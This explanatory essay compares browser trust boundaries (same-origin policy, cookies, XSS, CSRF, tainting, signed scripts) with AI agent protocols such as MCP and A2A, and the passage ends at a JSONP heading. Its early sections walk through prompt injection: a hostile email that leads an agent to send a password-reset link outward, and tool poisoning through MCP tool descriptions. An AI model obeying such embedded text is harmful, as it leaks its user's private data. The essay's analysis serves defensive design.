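# Lessons from browser security standards for AI agent protocols

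## What a trust boundary is, on the web and in AI agents

A trust boundary is a line in a computer system that data or authority should cross only under an enforced rule. Web browsers depend on these boundaries because a browser runs programs from many authors at once, some of them hostile, on a machine that also holds its owner's mail and bank sessions. Browser makers and standards bodies have worked since 1995 on the rules that keep those programs apart.

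A similar problem has recently arisen with AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message, and other software carries them out. Since late 2024, agents have increasingly connected to tools and to each other through shared protocols, mainly the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Thirty years of browser rules are an obvious place to look for guidance, but how much they offer depends on how similar the two problems are.

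### Two pages in one browser

Suppose someone has a bank's page open in one tab and, in another, a page whose owner wants their account details. Both pages contain scripts, which are programs, almost always written in JavaScript, that the browser downloads with the page and runs without asking. A script can read and change its own page and exchange data with servers. If nothing prevented it, a script on the hostile page could also read the account information in the bank's tab, according to Rutgers University's course notes on web security. Encrypting the connections to both sites would not stop this, because the script would read the bank's page inside the browser, after it has been decrypted.

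Browsers therefore sort content by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address, and treat everything from one origin as one party. They treat `https://bank.example` and `https://prizes.example` as different parties because the hosts differ. They also separate `https://bank.example` from `http://bank.example`, because anyone on the network path can tamper with the unencrypted version. Under the same-origin policy, script from one origin may not read or change content from another. This policy is the web's main trust boundary, and the browser enforces it whether or not either site cooperates.

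Within an origin, a piece of content's authority depends on where it ends up and what kind of content it is. If cnn.com includes a script from jquery.com, the script runs with the authority of cnn.com, so by including it, cnn.com trusts its author. An image has no authority. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), which defines origins for the web, explains that browsers tell the two apart by media type, the label that identifies a file as a picture, a page or something else.

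The policy restricts reading from other origins much more than sending to them. A page may link to any other site, display its images and submit forms to it. Barth notes that a browser that blocked requests to other origins would stop people from following hyperlinks between sites, which the web depends on. Many later security problems have come from allowing these requests.

### Cookies and the confused deputy

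HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use, keeps no record from one request to the next, so servers use cookies to connect requests. A cookie is a short piece of text that a server gives the browser and that the browser returns with later requests to the same server. After a login, it usually holds a session identifier, such as `SID=31d4d96e407aad42`, and the server treats whoever presents the identifier as the logged-in user. Browsers traditionally attached the cookie even when a page from another site had caused the request. This is an example of ambient authority, which is permission that attaches automatically to every request, whoever caused it.

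The danger of ambient authority is older than the web. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

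The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the file on the user's behalf. A confused deputy is a program like this compiler, with legitimate authority that someone else tricks it into using for them. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the operators and the user, with no way to specify which one a given write relied on. Extra checks did little to help. A ban on writing to the system directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and the conditions for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would then give the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could do only if they already had one.

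Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) repeats the Tymshare accident with a browser in place of the compiler. One site makes the browser send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the user's cookie, so the second site accepts the request as the user's own. The attacker never needs to see the cookie. When Netflix rented DVDs by post, a logged-in member who visited an unrelated page could have *Plan 9 from Outer Space* added to their queue. The page pointed to a Netflix address that added the film, and the browser fetched that address with the member's cookie. ING Direct, a bank, accepted transfers forged in this way in 2008, according to Rutgers University.

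Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues (2013) described CSRF as an abuse of ambient authority that makes the browser a confused deputy. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), a specification for cookies, gives a diagnosis close to Hardy's. The web address identifies what to act on, while the cookie carries the authorization. Because the two travel separately, an attacker can choose the address and the browser will supply the cookie.

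In cross-site scripting (XSS), the attacker instead plants script in a page of the target site, where it runs with that site's authority. For example, a search page might repeat the search term, as in "Results for pizza". An attacker sends the victim a link to that page with script as the search term. If the site copies the term into its page without encoding it as plain text, it lets data become an instruction, and the victim's browser runs the script as part of a page from the site's own origin. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because no content has crossed from one origin to another inside the browser.

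### An agent with two tools

An AI assistant might read its user's email through one tool and send messages through another. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such agents run. The application sends the language model the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model responds with a request to call a tool, the application makes the call, adds the result to the model's context (the text the model works from) and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the application stops it.

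The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The email tool returns five emails, which all go into the model's context. One is from an attacker and contains a paragraph telling the assistant to find the latest password-reset email and send its link to a certain address. If the model treats that paragraph as part of its task, it next calls the messaging tool with the link as the message. The application makes the call under the user's account. The messaging service sends the link because the request is well formed and comes from an account authorized to make it.

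Prompt injection occurs when a language model follows text in material it reads as if the text were an instruction from its user. The attack works because models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell the user's from an attacker's, as the Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledged on their blog in March 2026. Researchers disagree about to what extent better training can change that.

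The example combines the failures behind both browser attacks. Data was treated as an instruction, as in XSS, and an outsider chose an action for which a trusted program supplied the permission, as in CSRF. In one respect the agent's user is worse off than a CSRF victim, because the page behind a CSRF attack can send a request but normally cannot read the reply, whereas the hostile email made the agent read private data and send it out.

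The Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that an email search tool is neither safe nor dangerous by itself, because the risk depends on what else the agent can use in the same session. They drew on the work of the programmer Simon Willison, who calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". Researchers have demonstrated this kind of risk with a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, a tool that reads the calendar and another that runs code on the user's computer.

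The trust boundary is harder to place here than it was with the two tabs. The application can identify which tool each email came from, but it may not be able to identify which text in the context led to the model's next action. A browser can attach an Origin header to a request, which identifies whose content caused it. An MCP tool call carries the tool's name, the arguments and some details about the client software, but it has no standard field for the text that led the model to make the call.

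### The roles in MCP and A2A

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to tools and data. The AI application, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code, is called the host. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data, either on the user's own computer or over the network. The host creates a separate MCP client for each server, and each client connects only to its own server. The assistant in the example would be a host with two clients, one for the mail server and one for the messaging server. Every tool has a name, a definition of its inputs and a tool description in ordinary language, such as "Get current weather information for a location" (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The host combines the tools from all its servers into a single registry, and the model chooses from it based largely on the descriptions.

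Under one of the protocol's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host has to enforce this, and separate clients make it feasible. The model's context is still shared, though, and includes tool descriptions. A malicious server can put instructions in a description, which Bühler and colleagues call tool poisoning, and these can even change how the agent uses a tool from a different, legitimate server. They add that many servers run as part of the agent on the user's machine, with all of the agent's privileges there.

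Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, hosts should distrust a tool's description of its behaviour unless the server is trusted, and must get the user's consent before running any tool. The specification also states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles. MCP therefore specifies where a trust boundary, as defined at the start, should be, but each host has to implement it.

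A2A, which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. A client agent, acting for a user, sends a task over the web to a remote agent, which works on it and returns the result. The client agent learns what the remote agent can do from its Agent Card, a JSON document that lists the agent's identity, skills, address and authentication requirements. For example, a travel assistant might read the card of an airline's booking agent, send it a task and get an itinerary back. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, describes a task as having a state and a history, and would call the itinerary the task's artifact. The two agents don't have to show each other their plans or tools. This suits companies that want to keep those private, but it means the client agent has to judge an unfamiliar agent by its output and by a card that the agent's own operator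 wrote.

### Shipping, specifying and adopting

Three bodies write most of the web's rules, though none of them can make a company release software that follows those rules. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the protocols for moving data, including HTTP and cookies, in numbered documents called RFCs. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation, has published many browser standards. The WHATWG, which people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded in 2004, maintains the HTML standard.

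For this reason, a single date for a browser rule can mislead. A vendor ships a rule when it releases software that applies the rule. A standards body specifies the rule when it publishes a text precise enough for others to build from. Adoption comes when those whose cooperation the rule needs, such as rival browser makers, websites or MCP server developers, use it. These three events can happen in any order, and years apart.

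Cookies show how far a specification can differ from practice. Netscape shipped them in the mid-1990s and wrote its own description. The IETF published specifications in 1997 and 2000, and the second defined two new headers, Cookie2 and Set-Cookie2. Websites everywhere adopted cookies in the meantime, yet when Barth wrote the replacement in 2011, none of the three earlier documents described how cookies actually worked on the internet. The replacement recorded existing practice and deprecated the two headers. The IETF's *Protocol Action* approved draft 22 of a further revision.

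The same-origin policy also spread long before anyone specified it properly. Browsers were applying it in the 1990s, but the IETF did not define an origin until December 2011. The delay did less harm than one might expect because a browser that shipped the policy protected every site at once, without any work by the sites. An opt-in protection works only where a site or developer configures it, so it can still cover very little years after it has been shipped and specified.

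MCP's tool annotations are already an example of this. The protocol's March 2025 revision specified them as optional hints that a server can use to mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. A client should assume the worst about a tool without annotations. A year later, the MCP maintainers reported that many servers still shipped without them and that some clients applied the cautious defaults more strictly than others. No client let users filter tools by the hints. The nearest equivalent in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had switched on.

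## 1995–1998: Netscape builds the same-origin policy and tries to replace it

Brendan Eich invented JavaScript at Netscape in 1995. In his 2012 conference talk, *The Same-Origin Saga*, he recalled creating what became the same-origin policy "under duress" for versions 2, 3 and 4 of Netscape's browser, Navigator. Netscape also tried two more flexible schemes, data tainting in 1996 and signed scripts in 1997, but neither replaced the policy.

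Much of the pressure came from Microsoft. *JavaScript*, a history of the language by Wirfs-Brock and Eich (2020), says that Netscape turned down a low offer from Microsoft in late 1994 and then expected Microsoft to attack its business directly. Eich joined Netscape on 3 April 1995, wrote a prototype of the language in ten days that May, and had until August to finish the features for Navigator 2.0, which included whatever was working, or nearly working, by then. He spent the same summer connecting the language to web pages. Once scripts could read pages, Netscape needed a rule about which pages they could read.

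### Which release introduced the policy

Netscape stopped scripts from reading the user's browsing history while Navigator 2.0 was still in beta, but the finished version had other holes. Flanagan's *Security Holes and Security Hobbles*, part of a programming manual from the period, describes several. A script could open the browser's list of cached files in an invisible frame, read the links in it, and use a hidden form to send them to a server. The same method worked on the folders of the user's hard disk. Another script collected visitors' email addresses by making the browser email an empty form as soon as the page loaded.

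In February 1996 a developer complained on a Netscape newsgroup that JavaScript's security policy seemed to consist of blocking individual holes as people found them. Eich replied on 29 February, in *THIS is the official word* (1996), that a general rule required a script and the documents it examined to come from the same server. A bug in version 2.0 had left directory listings outside the rule. Netscape had missed it because other checks happened to stop the page that first demonstrated the problem. Eich announced that version 2.01 would fix the directory and email holes and let users turn JavaScript off. TidBITS's *Netscape Posts Two Updates* pointed out that sites that relied heavily on JavaScript, including Netscape's own, might not load properly with it turned off.

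People found new holes almost as soon as 2.01 came out. Netscape responded with 2.02, in which a script could not read anything in a window or frame whose contents came from a different server. According to Flanagan, this closed a whole class of attacks. A script from the internet could also no longer open a window onto a company's internal network and read what was there.

This history explains why accounts disagree about which version introduced the policy. Netscape's handbook for Navigator 3.0 gave 2.02 as the first version with the restriction, while Ruderman's *The Same Origin Policy*, a page on Mozilla's website, gives 2.0. Netscape's later guide, *JavaScript Security in Communicator 4.x*, accounts for both versions. It dates the policy to 2.0, "with necessary coverage fixes" in 2.01 and 2.02. Eich's post supports this, since he described the rule and the bug in it about two months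 before 2.02. Navigator 2.0 therefore introduced the policy, and 2.02 was the first version to apply it generally.

The installation notes that Netscape (1996) supplied with Navigator 2.02 are dated 29 April 1996, though some accounts place the release in 1995. Wirfs-Brock and Eich date the finished 2.0 to March 1996, but in a February post Eich wrote as if it had already shipped.

Microsoft's Internet Explorer 3.0 did not have the rule, so a website's protection still depended on which browser its visitor used. Flanagan explains that a script could load the Windows Start menu folder into a hidden frame and find out which programs the user had installed.

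### How the check worked

*JavaScript Security*, Netscape's guide for Navigator 4.0, describes the check. Navigator kept only the protocol, host and port (if given) from each page's address, and associated the result with the page and its scripts. When a script tried to read or change a protected item in another window or frame, Navigator compared the two results and refused access unless they matched. The check gave the following results for a script on `http://company.com/dir/page.html`.

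| Other page | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `http://company.com/dir2/other.html` | Allowed | The directory does not count |
| `http://www.company.com/dir/other.html` | Refused | Different host |
| `https://company.com/secure.html` | Refused | Different protocol |
| `http://company.com:80/dir/etc.html` | Refused | Only one address includes a port |

The last result is odd because port 80 is the standard port for unencrypted web pages, so both addresses lead to the same server. Navigator treated them as different because it compared their text. The written definition of 2011 removed this quirk.

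The check also relied on a list of protected properties. Scripts from another origin could not read or change a document's cookies, forms, links, title or address. They could read its other properties but not change them, so anything Netscape forgot to list could be read. In Navigator 3.0, the check protected a page's list of forms, but a script could still reach a named form directly. Netscape fixed this in 4.0 and warned that the change might break existing pages.

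Local files were another weak spot. Their addresses contain no server name, so browsers generally treated them as one origin, and a web page saved to disk could read other files there. A page on the web could also load a script file from the visitor's disk until Netscape blocked this in version 4.0. Users could still restore the old behaviour with a setting.

Because the check ignored directories, it didn't protect sites on the same host from each other. In *A User's and Programmer's View of the New JavaScript Security Model*, Anupam, Kristol and Mayer (1999) describe an online mall with a pet shop and a toy shop at different paths on `e-mall.com`. If a customer had both shops open, a script from the pet shop could read the card number they typed into the toy shop's checkout page, even over an encrypted connection. The three Bell Labs researchers built a version of Netscape's browser in which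 each page could list the addresses whose scripts it trusted, down to the directory. In *Beware of Finer-Grained Origins*, Jackson and Barth (2008) showed that attackers could get around boundaries this fine, partly by exploiting the way pages import scripts, which gives reason to doubt that the Bell Labs design would have held.

### Borrowed scripts and merged hosts

Two early exceptions to the same-origin policy lasted, and one of them is importing scripts. Navigator 2.0 could only run scripts written into the page itself. By version 3.0, a page could load a script file from any server. The imported script ran with the page's authority, like the jquery.com script on cnn.com, so the site had to keep trusting the other server for as long as the link remained.

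Eich still listed this among the web's unfixed bugs in 2009. In slides titled *JavaScript Security*, he noted that a site using a map script from Google had to trust Google with everything on the page. He also mentioned perl.com, a programming site where a script loaded from elsewhere had sent visitors to a pornographic site.

The other exception, `document.domain`, was for large sites that used several servers. A script on `www.company.com` could set this property to `company.com`, and Navigator would use the shorter name in later checks, so the page could exchange data with pages on `company.com`. A site could only shorten its own name. In Ruderman's example, `company.com` could not set the property to `othercompany.com`.

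The property was the only tool available for sharing data between two hosts, but it could not limit access to a particular partner. If `orders.company.com` shortened its name to `company.com` to work with `catalog.company.com`, a page on `guestbook.company.com could` shorten its name in the same way and gain the same access. An attacker who planted a script in the guestbook could then reach the orders page too.

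### Data tainting in Navigator 3.0

The same-origin policy controls what a script can read. Eich's February 1996 post also announced a plan to let scripts read private data but control where they could send it. A script could send data out only by requesting a web address or submitting a form, so the browser would need few checks, and he thought these would be easier to get right.

Flanagan's *The Data-Tainting Security Model* gives a programmer's reasons for preferring data tainting to the same-origin policy. The same-origin policy stopped harmless scripts along with hostile ones. For example, a debugger hosted on one website could not read the pages that developers on other sites wanted to debug. The policy had also developed as people found and fixed security holes, and nobody could know when they had found the last one. A rule that covered every way a script could send data out would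 not depend on anticipating each attack. The programming language Perl already used a similar method, and Flanagan expected data tainting to become the default in Navigator 4.0.

Netscape included data tainting in Navigator 3.0, released in August 1996. The browser labelled private values, such as cookies, links, form entries and browsing history, with a different label for each server's data. The label spread to anything a script made from the data, such as an excerpt from a labelled text or a longer text that included it. A site could remove its own label from a value but not another site's.

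Suppose a script on `prizes.example` read an account balance from an open page at `bank.example`. With tainting on, Navigator would allow this, but the balance would carry the bank's label. If the script added the balance to the end of an address on its own server, the whole address would carry the label too. When the script requested that address, the label would not match the destination, so Navigator would show a dialog where the user could confirm or cancel the request. A script could send the balance back to the bank without a dialog.

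Labelling values was not enough, because a script can copy a secret without assigning it to another variable. If a variable called `secret` is either true or false, a script can test it and then set a second variable, `copy`, to true or false to match. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow. To catch it, Netscape gave each window a "taint accumulator", which collected the labels of the values its scripts tested. Navigator checked the accumulator before letting a script send anything.

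Very few people probably used tainting. It was off by default, and Windows users had to turn it on by editing a system settings file before starting the browser. Macintosh users needed a special editing program. Flanagan warned that anyone who turned it on would spend a lot of time answering dialogs, and said the unfinished user interface was one of the main reasons Netscape had left it off.

Netscape removed tainting from Navigator 4.0 in June 1997. The guide for that version gives one reason, that signed scripts "provide greater security than tainting", but offers no argument or test results to support it. Eich gave a fuller explanation in 2008, in reply to Mascaro's *ES4 Security* (2008), a post on a mailing list about the next version of JavaScript. He recalled that testers had attacked the system hard and that implicit flows had defeated it.

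It was hard to decide when to clear the accumulator. After a script tests a secret, only some of what it does next depends on the result. To identify those parts, the browser would have had to analyse the script's code before running it. Navigator did not do this, and it would have been difficult because JavaScript programs can replace their own functions as they run. If a script tested another server's data, its window therefore usually kept that server's label until the user left the page. Labels from different servers accumulated, and Eich called the system "too pessimistic".

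The man who built the system recalled this eleven years after its removal. But his account fits what Flanagan wrote while tainting was still in the browser, because a label that spreads too far produces dialogs about harmless requests. No comparable account by Netscape from 1997 has turned up.

Tainting would arguably also have made the web less safe. *Lessons in history*, a 2012 blog post, argues that scripts could still have passed on what they had observed about labelled data. Netscape's accumulator defended against the most obvious way of doing this, but not against others. For instance, a script can signal a secret through the time it takes to do something, and Eich still listed timing as an open problem in his 2009 slides.

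Those slides describe how Mozilla and two Californian universities tried to revive the idea. Their system, FlowSafe, stopped a script whenever code that depended on a secret was about to change an unlabelled value. In prototypes, labelling every value slowed programs by a factor of 1.7, compared with 1.2 for labelling only where necessary. Eich was unsure whether a browser that stopped scripts this way would be usable. Researchers have since proposed similar labels for the data that AI agents handle.

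### Signed scripts in Navigator 4.0

Netscape replaced tainting with a scheme from Java, another programming language that browsers ran at the time. A script's permissions now depended on who had written it. Developers used a Netscape tool to add a digital signature to their scripts. The signature let the browser confirm the signer's identity and check that nobody had altered the script since, but it didn't show that the script was safe.

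A signed script could ask for specific privileges. Oracle's *JavaScript Security*, a later edition of Netscape's guide, lists them. One let a script send email in the user's name, another let it read any file on the computer, and a third, `UniversalBrowserRead`, let it read documents from any origin. When a script requested a privilege, Navigator could show the user the signer's identity and ask whether to grant it. If the user agreed, the privilege lasted until the function that requested it finished running.

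This was hard to do safely because JavaScript lets one script on a page redefine another's functions, so an unsigned script could change what a signed script did with its privileges. Netscape therefore treated every script on a page as signed only by the signers they all had in common. If Alice and Bob had both signed one script and only Alice had signed another, the page counted as signed by Alice alone.

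An unsigned script had a more drastic effect. Navigator kept a set of identities, called principals, for each script. Every script had the origin of its page as one principal, and a signed script also had its signer. Suppose that a page from `shop.example` contained one script signed by Alice and one unsigned script:

- The signed script had the principals {Alice, `shop.example`}.
- The unsigned script had only {`shop.example`}.
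- The intersection of the two sets was {`shop.example`}, the same as for a page with no signatures at all.

Navigator therefore treated both scripts as unsigned, even the functions that Alice's script had defined before the browser reached the unsigned one. A developer could prevent this by putting the unsigned script in a layer, a separate region of the page with its own principals. The signed script then kept its privileges, but the unsigned one could not access anything outside its layer.

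The intersection rule was nearly the reverse of the rule for borrowed scripts. A less trusted script took authority away from the whole page instead of gaining the page's authority. This was safer, but a single unsigned script, such as an advertisement or visitor counter, could disable the features the developer had signed the page to get.

In 1999 Anupam and colleagues described signed scripts as "not yet very popular", partly because ordinary users had trouble understanding what they were agreeing to when they granted a privilege. Browsers still supported code signing in 2008, when Jackson and Barth found that the lack of any barrier between pages of the same origin weakened it. In a reply to Mascaro that year, Eich called the same-origin policy the model "under which we all suffer still", and code signing was by then at most an addition to it.

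## 2000–2011: Cross-site attacks and the first written definition of origin

By 2000 people used websites for email, shopping and banking, and the same-origin policy was still the main barrier between those sites inside the browser. It did not stop injected scripts (XSS) or forged requests (CSRF), and security researchers publicly described both attacks in the first half of that year.

### Cross-site scripting

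Microsoft's engineers began studying script injection in mid-December 1999. The company's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009) lists the names they considered on 16 January 2000, including "Synthesized Scripting" and "Fraudulent Scripting". They settled on "Cross Site Scripting" the next day. On 2 February, the CERT Coordination Center, a security response group at Carnegie Mellon University, issued an advisory about the attack with several US government bodies. Hours later, Shockro forwarded the text to Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, in *Fwd* (2000) and asked whether the problem was more than an annoyance.

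According to the advisory, operators of discussion sites already knew that a member might post a message containing script, and most of them filtered messages. Many other sites had overlooked text that went back only to the person who sent it, since nobody would deliberately attack themselves. But an attacker's link could make a visitor send malicious script, as in the search page example, and the script could then copy whatever the visitor typed into a form. Encryption did not help, because the browser and the site encrypted the script along with everything else. CERT had no reports yet of anyone exploiting the flaw.

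The browser had applied the same-origin policy correctly in these attacks, although CERT called them violations of it. Microsoft's *Cross-Site Scripting Security Exposure Executive Summary* (2000) therefore assigned most of the repair work to websites, whose programmers would have to examine every page by hand because no tool could do it. In 2009 Microsoft hoped cross-site scripting would be gone within ten years, but it dealt with more than 970 cases between January 2024 and mid-2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

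### The Samy worm

MySpace, a social network with over 32 million users, tried to filter scripts out of its members' profiles. In October 2005 a member called Samy got around the filter by splitting the word "javascript" with a line break. *Spectator*, by Livshits and Cui, reports that Internet Explorer and some versions of Safari still ran the script.

When another member viewed Samy's profile, the script added Samy to the viewer's friends, wrote "but most of all, samy is my hero" on the viewer's profile and copied itself there. It then spread the same way to anyone who viewed that profile. The script used XMLHttpRequest, a browser feature that lets a script send requests in the background and read the replies. The same-origin policy allowed this because the script and the pages it changed all belonged to MySpace. The browser attached the viewer's cookie to each request.

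Grossman (2007), in *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses*, counted over a million altered MySpace profiles in the first 24 hours, while Livshits and Cui put the total at close to a million. MySpace had to shut its site down to stop the worm. By Grossman's figures, the earlier worms Code Red and Blaster infected about 359,000 and 336,000 computers on their first days. The comparison exaggerates the MySpace worm's damage, since it altered web profiles while the earlier worms infected whole computers. Grossman had founded a web security company, which gave him a commercial interest in the threat.

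### Cross-site request forgery

Forged requests took longer to get a name. *ClientSideTrojan*, a page by the developers of Zope, a system for managing websites, describes someone who logs in to the tool that runs their web server and later opens a link from an email. The linked page makes the browser send the tool a command to delete the server, and the tool carries it out because the browser is still logged in. The developers pointed out that the web had ways to check who a user was and what they were allowed to do, but not whether they meant to do it.

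Sitaker (2000) raised the problem on Bugtraq on 9 May 2000, in *"ClientSideTrojan" bug*, and identified it as a confused deputy. Like Hardy, Sitaker thought the real answer was capabilities, where anyone who knew a web address would have permission to use it. This was unsafe on the web as it stood because proxies and server logs recorded addresses, and browsers disclosed them in the Referer header, which gives a site the address of the page a visitor came from.

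The name came from Peter W (2001), in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, a Bugtraq post of 15 June 2001. It answered a warning about message boards that let members post images. A member could enter the address of a command where the board expected a picture, and every reader's browser would send the command. Peter W replied that filtering the images would not solve this, because a forged request could come from any page or email. The site that received the request had to detect it, and none of the options was painless:

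- A site could accept commands only as form submissions. This "raises the bar", but a script can submit a form.
- It could check the Referer header, which Peter W called "the 90% solution". That locked out people whose software removed the header. It also failed on webmail, where an attacker's message appears on the site's own pages.
- It could put a one-time code in each form and refuse any submission without it. This was the strongest option, but it could break the browser's back button.

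The one-time code depends on the same-origin policy, which prevents an attacker's page from reading the real form to learn the code, even though the page can send a forged request. An XSS flaw on the site removes this protection because injected script can read the form.

Seven years later many sites still had no such defence. Zeller and Felten (2008), in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, surveyed about ten popular websites and described serious flaws in four. At ING Direct, a savings bank with 4.1 million customers, a hostile page could make a customer's browser open a new account, add the attacker as a payee and send them money. The bank asked for confirmation at each stage, but the attacker could predict the confirmation requests and forge them too. The paper reports no thefts, and the bank fixed the flaw before publication.

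Other sites responded at very different speeds. MetaFilter, a discussion site, fixed its flaw in under two days. The New York Times learned in September 2007 that its site could reveal a reader's email address, and fixed the flaw about a year later, after *Popular Websites Vulnerable to Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks* (Zeller, 2008) had made it public. Part of the problem was that few people knew about CSRF. When Zeller and Felten searched a large library of computing papers, they found 72 on cross-site scripting and four on CSRF.

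### Nine browsers without a common rule

Even developers who took security seriously had no document describing what browsers would enforce. In Google's *Browser Security Handbook, part 2*, Zalewski (2008) compared nine browser versions and found that the same-origin policy was a group of mechanisms with "some superficial resemblance" rather than a single policy.

| Behaviour | Browsers that allowed it | Browsers that did not |
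|---|---|---|
| A page shortens its host name to a whole top-level domain, such as `com` | Firefox 2, Safari, Chrome, Android | Internet Explorer 6–8, Firefox 3, Opera |
| A page saved on disk reads unrelated local files | Internet Explorer 6–8, Firefox 2, Opera | Firefox 3, Safari, Chrome |
| A site limits a cookie to a single host name | Firefox 2 and 3, Safari, Opera, Chrome, Android | Internet Explorer 6–8 |
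| An unencrypted page overwrites a cookie reserved for encrypted connections | All nine | None |

The first difference was less dangerous than it looks, because `document.domain` worked only if both pages shortened their names to the same value. Others affected ordinary sites. For example, Internet Explorer ignored the port when a script accessed another page, though it checked the port for XMLHttpRequest. If a company ran its public site and its administration tool on two ports of one server, Firefox treated them as separate origins, while Internet Explorer treated them as the same origin. Careful developers therefore had to plan for the weakest browser visitors might use.

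### Cookies and their separate boundary

Even a browser that checked origins perfectly would have used a different boundary for cookies. By default, browsers sent a cookie to every address on the same host, whatever the port or protocol. A site could widen this range to related hosts or narrow it to a path.

Two origins could share a cookie. A script from `http://bank.example` cannot read a page from `https://bank.example`, but both addresses use the same cookies. The bank could mark a cookie "secure" to keep it off unencrypted connections, but an attacker on the network could still replace the cookie by tampering with an unencrypted page. The new cookie could, for instance, log the customer in to the attacker's account.

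Paths caused the opposite problem. The toy shop on `e-mall.com` could limit its cookie to its own path, and the browser would not send the cookie to the pet shop. But both shops were in one origin, so a script from the pet shop could open a toy shop page in a frame and read the cookie there.

When a site widened a cookie's range, the browser also had to determine which hosts shared an owner. Hosts under `example.com` usually have one owner, while those under `co.uk` have many. The web's naming system does not mark this difference, so browser makers had to collect exceptions such as `co.uk` themselves. Only four of the nine browsers passed all three of Zalewski's tests for overly broad cookies.

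Microsoft had meanwhile introduced `httponly`, a flag that hid a cookie from scripts so that injected script could not steal it. Zalewski thought the flag gave minimal protection, because the script could still act on the site as the logged-in user. The Samy worm had spread that way, without stealing anyone's cookie.

### The definition of 2011

The IETF published Barth's definition of an origin on 11 December 2011. For an ordinary web address, a browser computes the origin as follows:

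1. Take the scheme, such as `http`, in lower case.
2. Take the host, also in lower case.
3. Take the port, or the scheme's default port if the address does not include one.

Two addresses have the same origin only if all three parts are identical. Some addresses have no host, such as a `data:` address, which contains the content itself. The browser gives each such address a new unique identifier as its origin, so a `data:` address does not even have the same origin as itself. For local files, Barth recommended unique identifiers as the safest choice but let each browser maker decide, which left one of the old differences between browsers in place.

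Browsers had handled ports in three different ways before the port rule settled the matter. The table shows whether a script on `http://company.com/dir/page.html` could read each of two other pages.

| Other page | Navigator 4.0 | Internet Explorer 6–8 | 2011 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| `http://company.com:80/dir/etc.html` | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| `http://company.com:8080/dir/etc.html` | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

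Navigator had refused the port 80 page because it compared addresses as text. Under the 2011 definition, the browser fills in the missing port before comparing addresses, so both become (`http`, `company.com`, 80). Internet Explorer correctly allowed the port 80 page, but only because it ignored ports, so it also let the script read a page on port 8080, which might belong to an unrelated program.

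Barth also specified the Origin header, which identifies the source of a request. If a page on `http://prizes.example` triggers a transfer at a bank, the header reads `Origin: http://prizes.example`, and the bank can refuse the transfer. The header omits the rest of the page's address, so it reveals less than Referer, and people have less reason to remove it. But browsers did not have to send it, and in contexts they considered private they had to send `null` instead of the origin. A bank that received no header could not tell whether the request was genuine or forged.

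### Barth's account of the policy's flaws

Barth wrote that the policy had "evolved largely organically" and called the size of an origin "a historical artifact". If a university hosts every student's pages under `https://example.edu/`, they all share one origin, as the shops in the online mall did. Barth also recorded that browser makers had tried taint tracking and found it hard to implement, which fits Eich's recollection of Navigator 3.0.

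A deeper weakness is that the policy gives a script ambient authority over everything in its origin. Barth observed that if a script could act only on objects it had references to, an attacker would gain nothing by injecting one into someone else's page. This is close to Hardy's 1988 remedy, but Barth did not propose redesigning the web this way.

The more modest advice to designers of new features is to make important differences in trust visible in addresses. Because encrypted pages have `https` addresses, a page can require a script to load over an encrypted connection. An IETF specification from 2000 allowed both encrypted and unencrypted pages to use `http`. If both had used `http`, a page would have had no way to require encryption for the script.

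Designers should also grant a privilege to a whole origin or to none of it. Suppose a browser let a site's `/calls` page use the microphone but not its `/comments` page. This restriction would not create a trust boundary, because browsers do not isolate pages within an origin. An attacker who injected script into the comments could open the calls page in a frame and use the microphone from there.

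### The cost of sixteen years without a definition

Zalewski blamed the same-origin policy's ambiguities for many browser security flaws, though nobody can say how many an earlier standard would have prevented. The most lasting consequence of the delay was probably that cookies follow different rules from origins. A definition in the 1990s might have aligned the two while few sites depended on cookies. By 2011, Barth could only warn that the mismatch led to vulnerabilities.

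An earlier written definition of origin would not have prevented XSS or CSRF, because both came from the design of the same-origin policy, which the 2011 text kept. A standard written in 1996 might also have made Navigator's treatment of port 80 permanent.

Because Netscape shipped the same-origin policy early, every website had some protection years before most developers had heard of cross-site attacks. The Samy worm ran in about a million browsers, many of them presumably also logged in to mail or a bank, and the policy stopped it from reading those other sites. Livshits and Cui noted that the policy makes it difficult for such worms to spread from one site to another. However, the policy would not have stopped the worm from sending requests, and Grossman warned that a more malicious author could have used the same browsers to attack any site their owners were logged in to.

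## 2005–2014: Browser vendors agree on how sites may share data

By 2005 many developers wanted to build pages that combined data from several sites. The same-origin policy stopped a script from reading another site's responses, even if that site's owner wanted to share them. Developers found workarounds, and browser makers spent most of the next decade agreeing on a safer alternative to them, Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS).

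### JSONP

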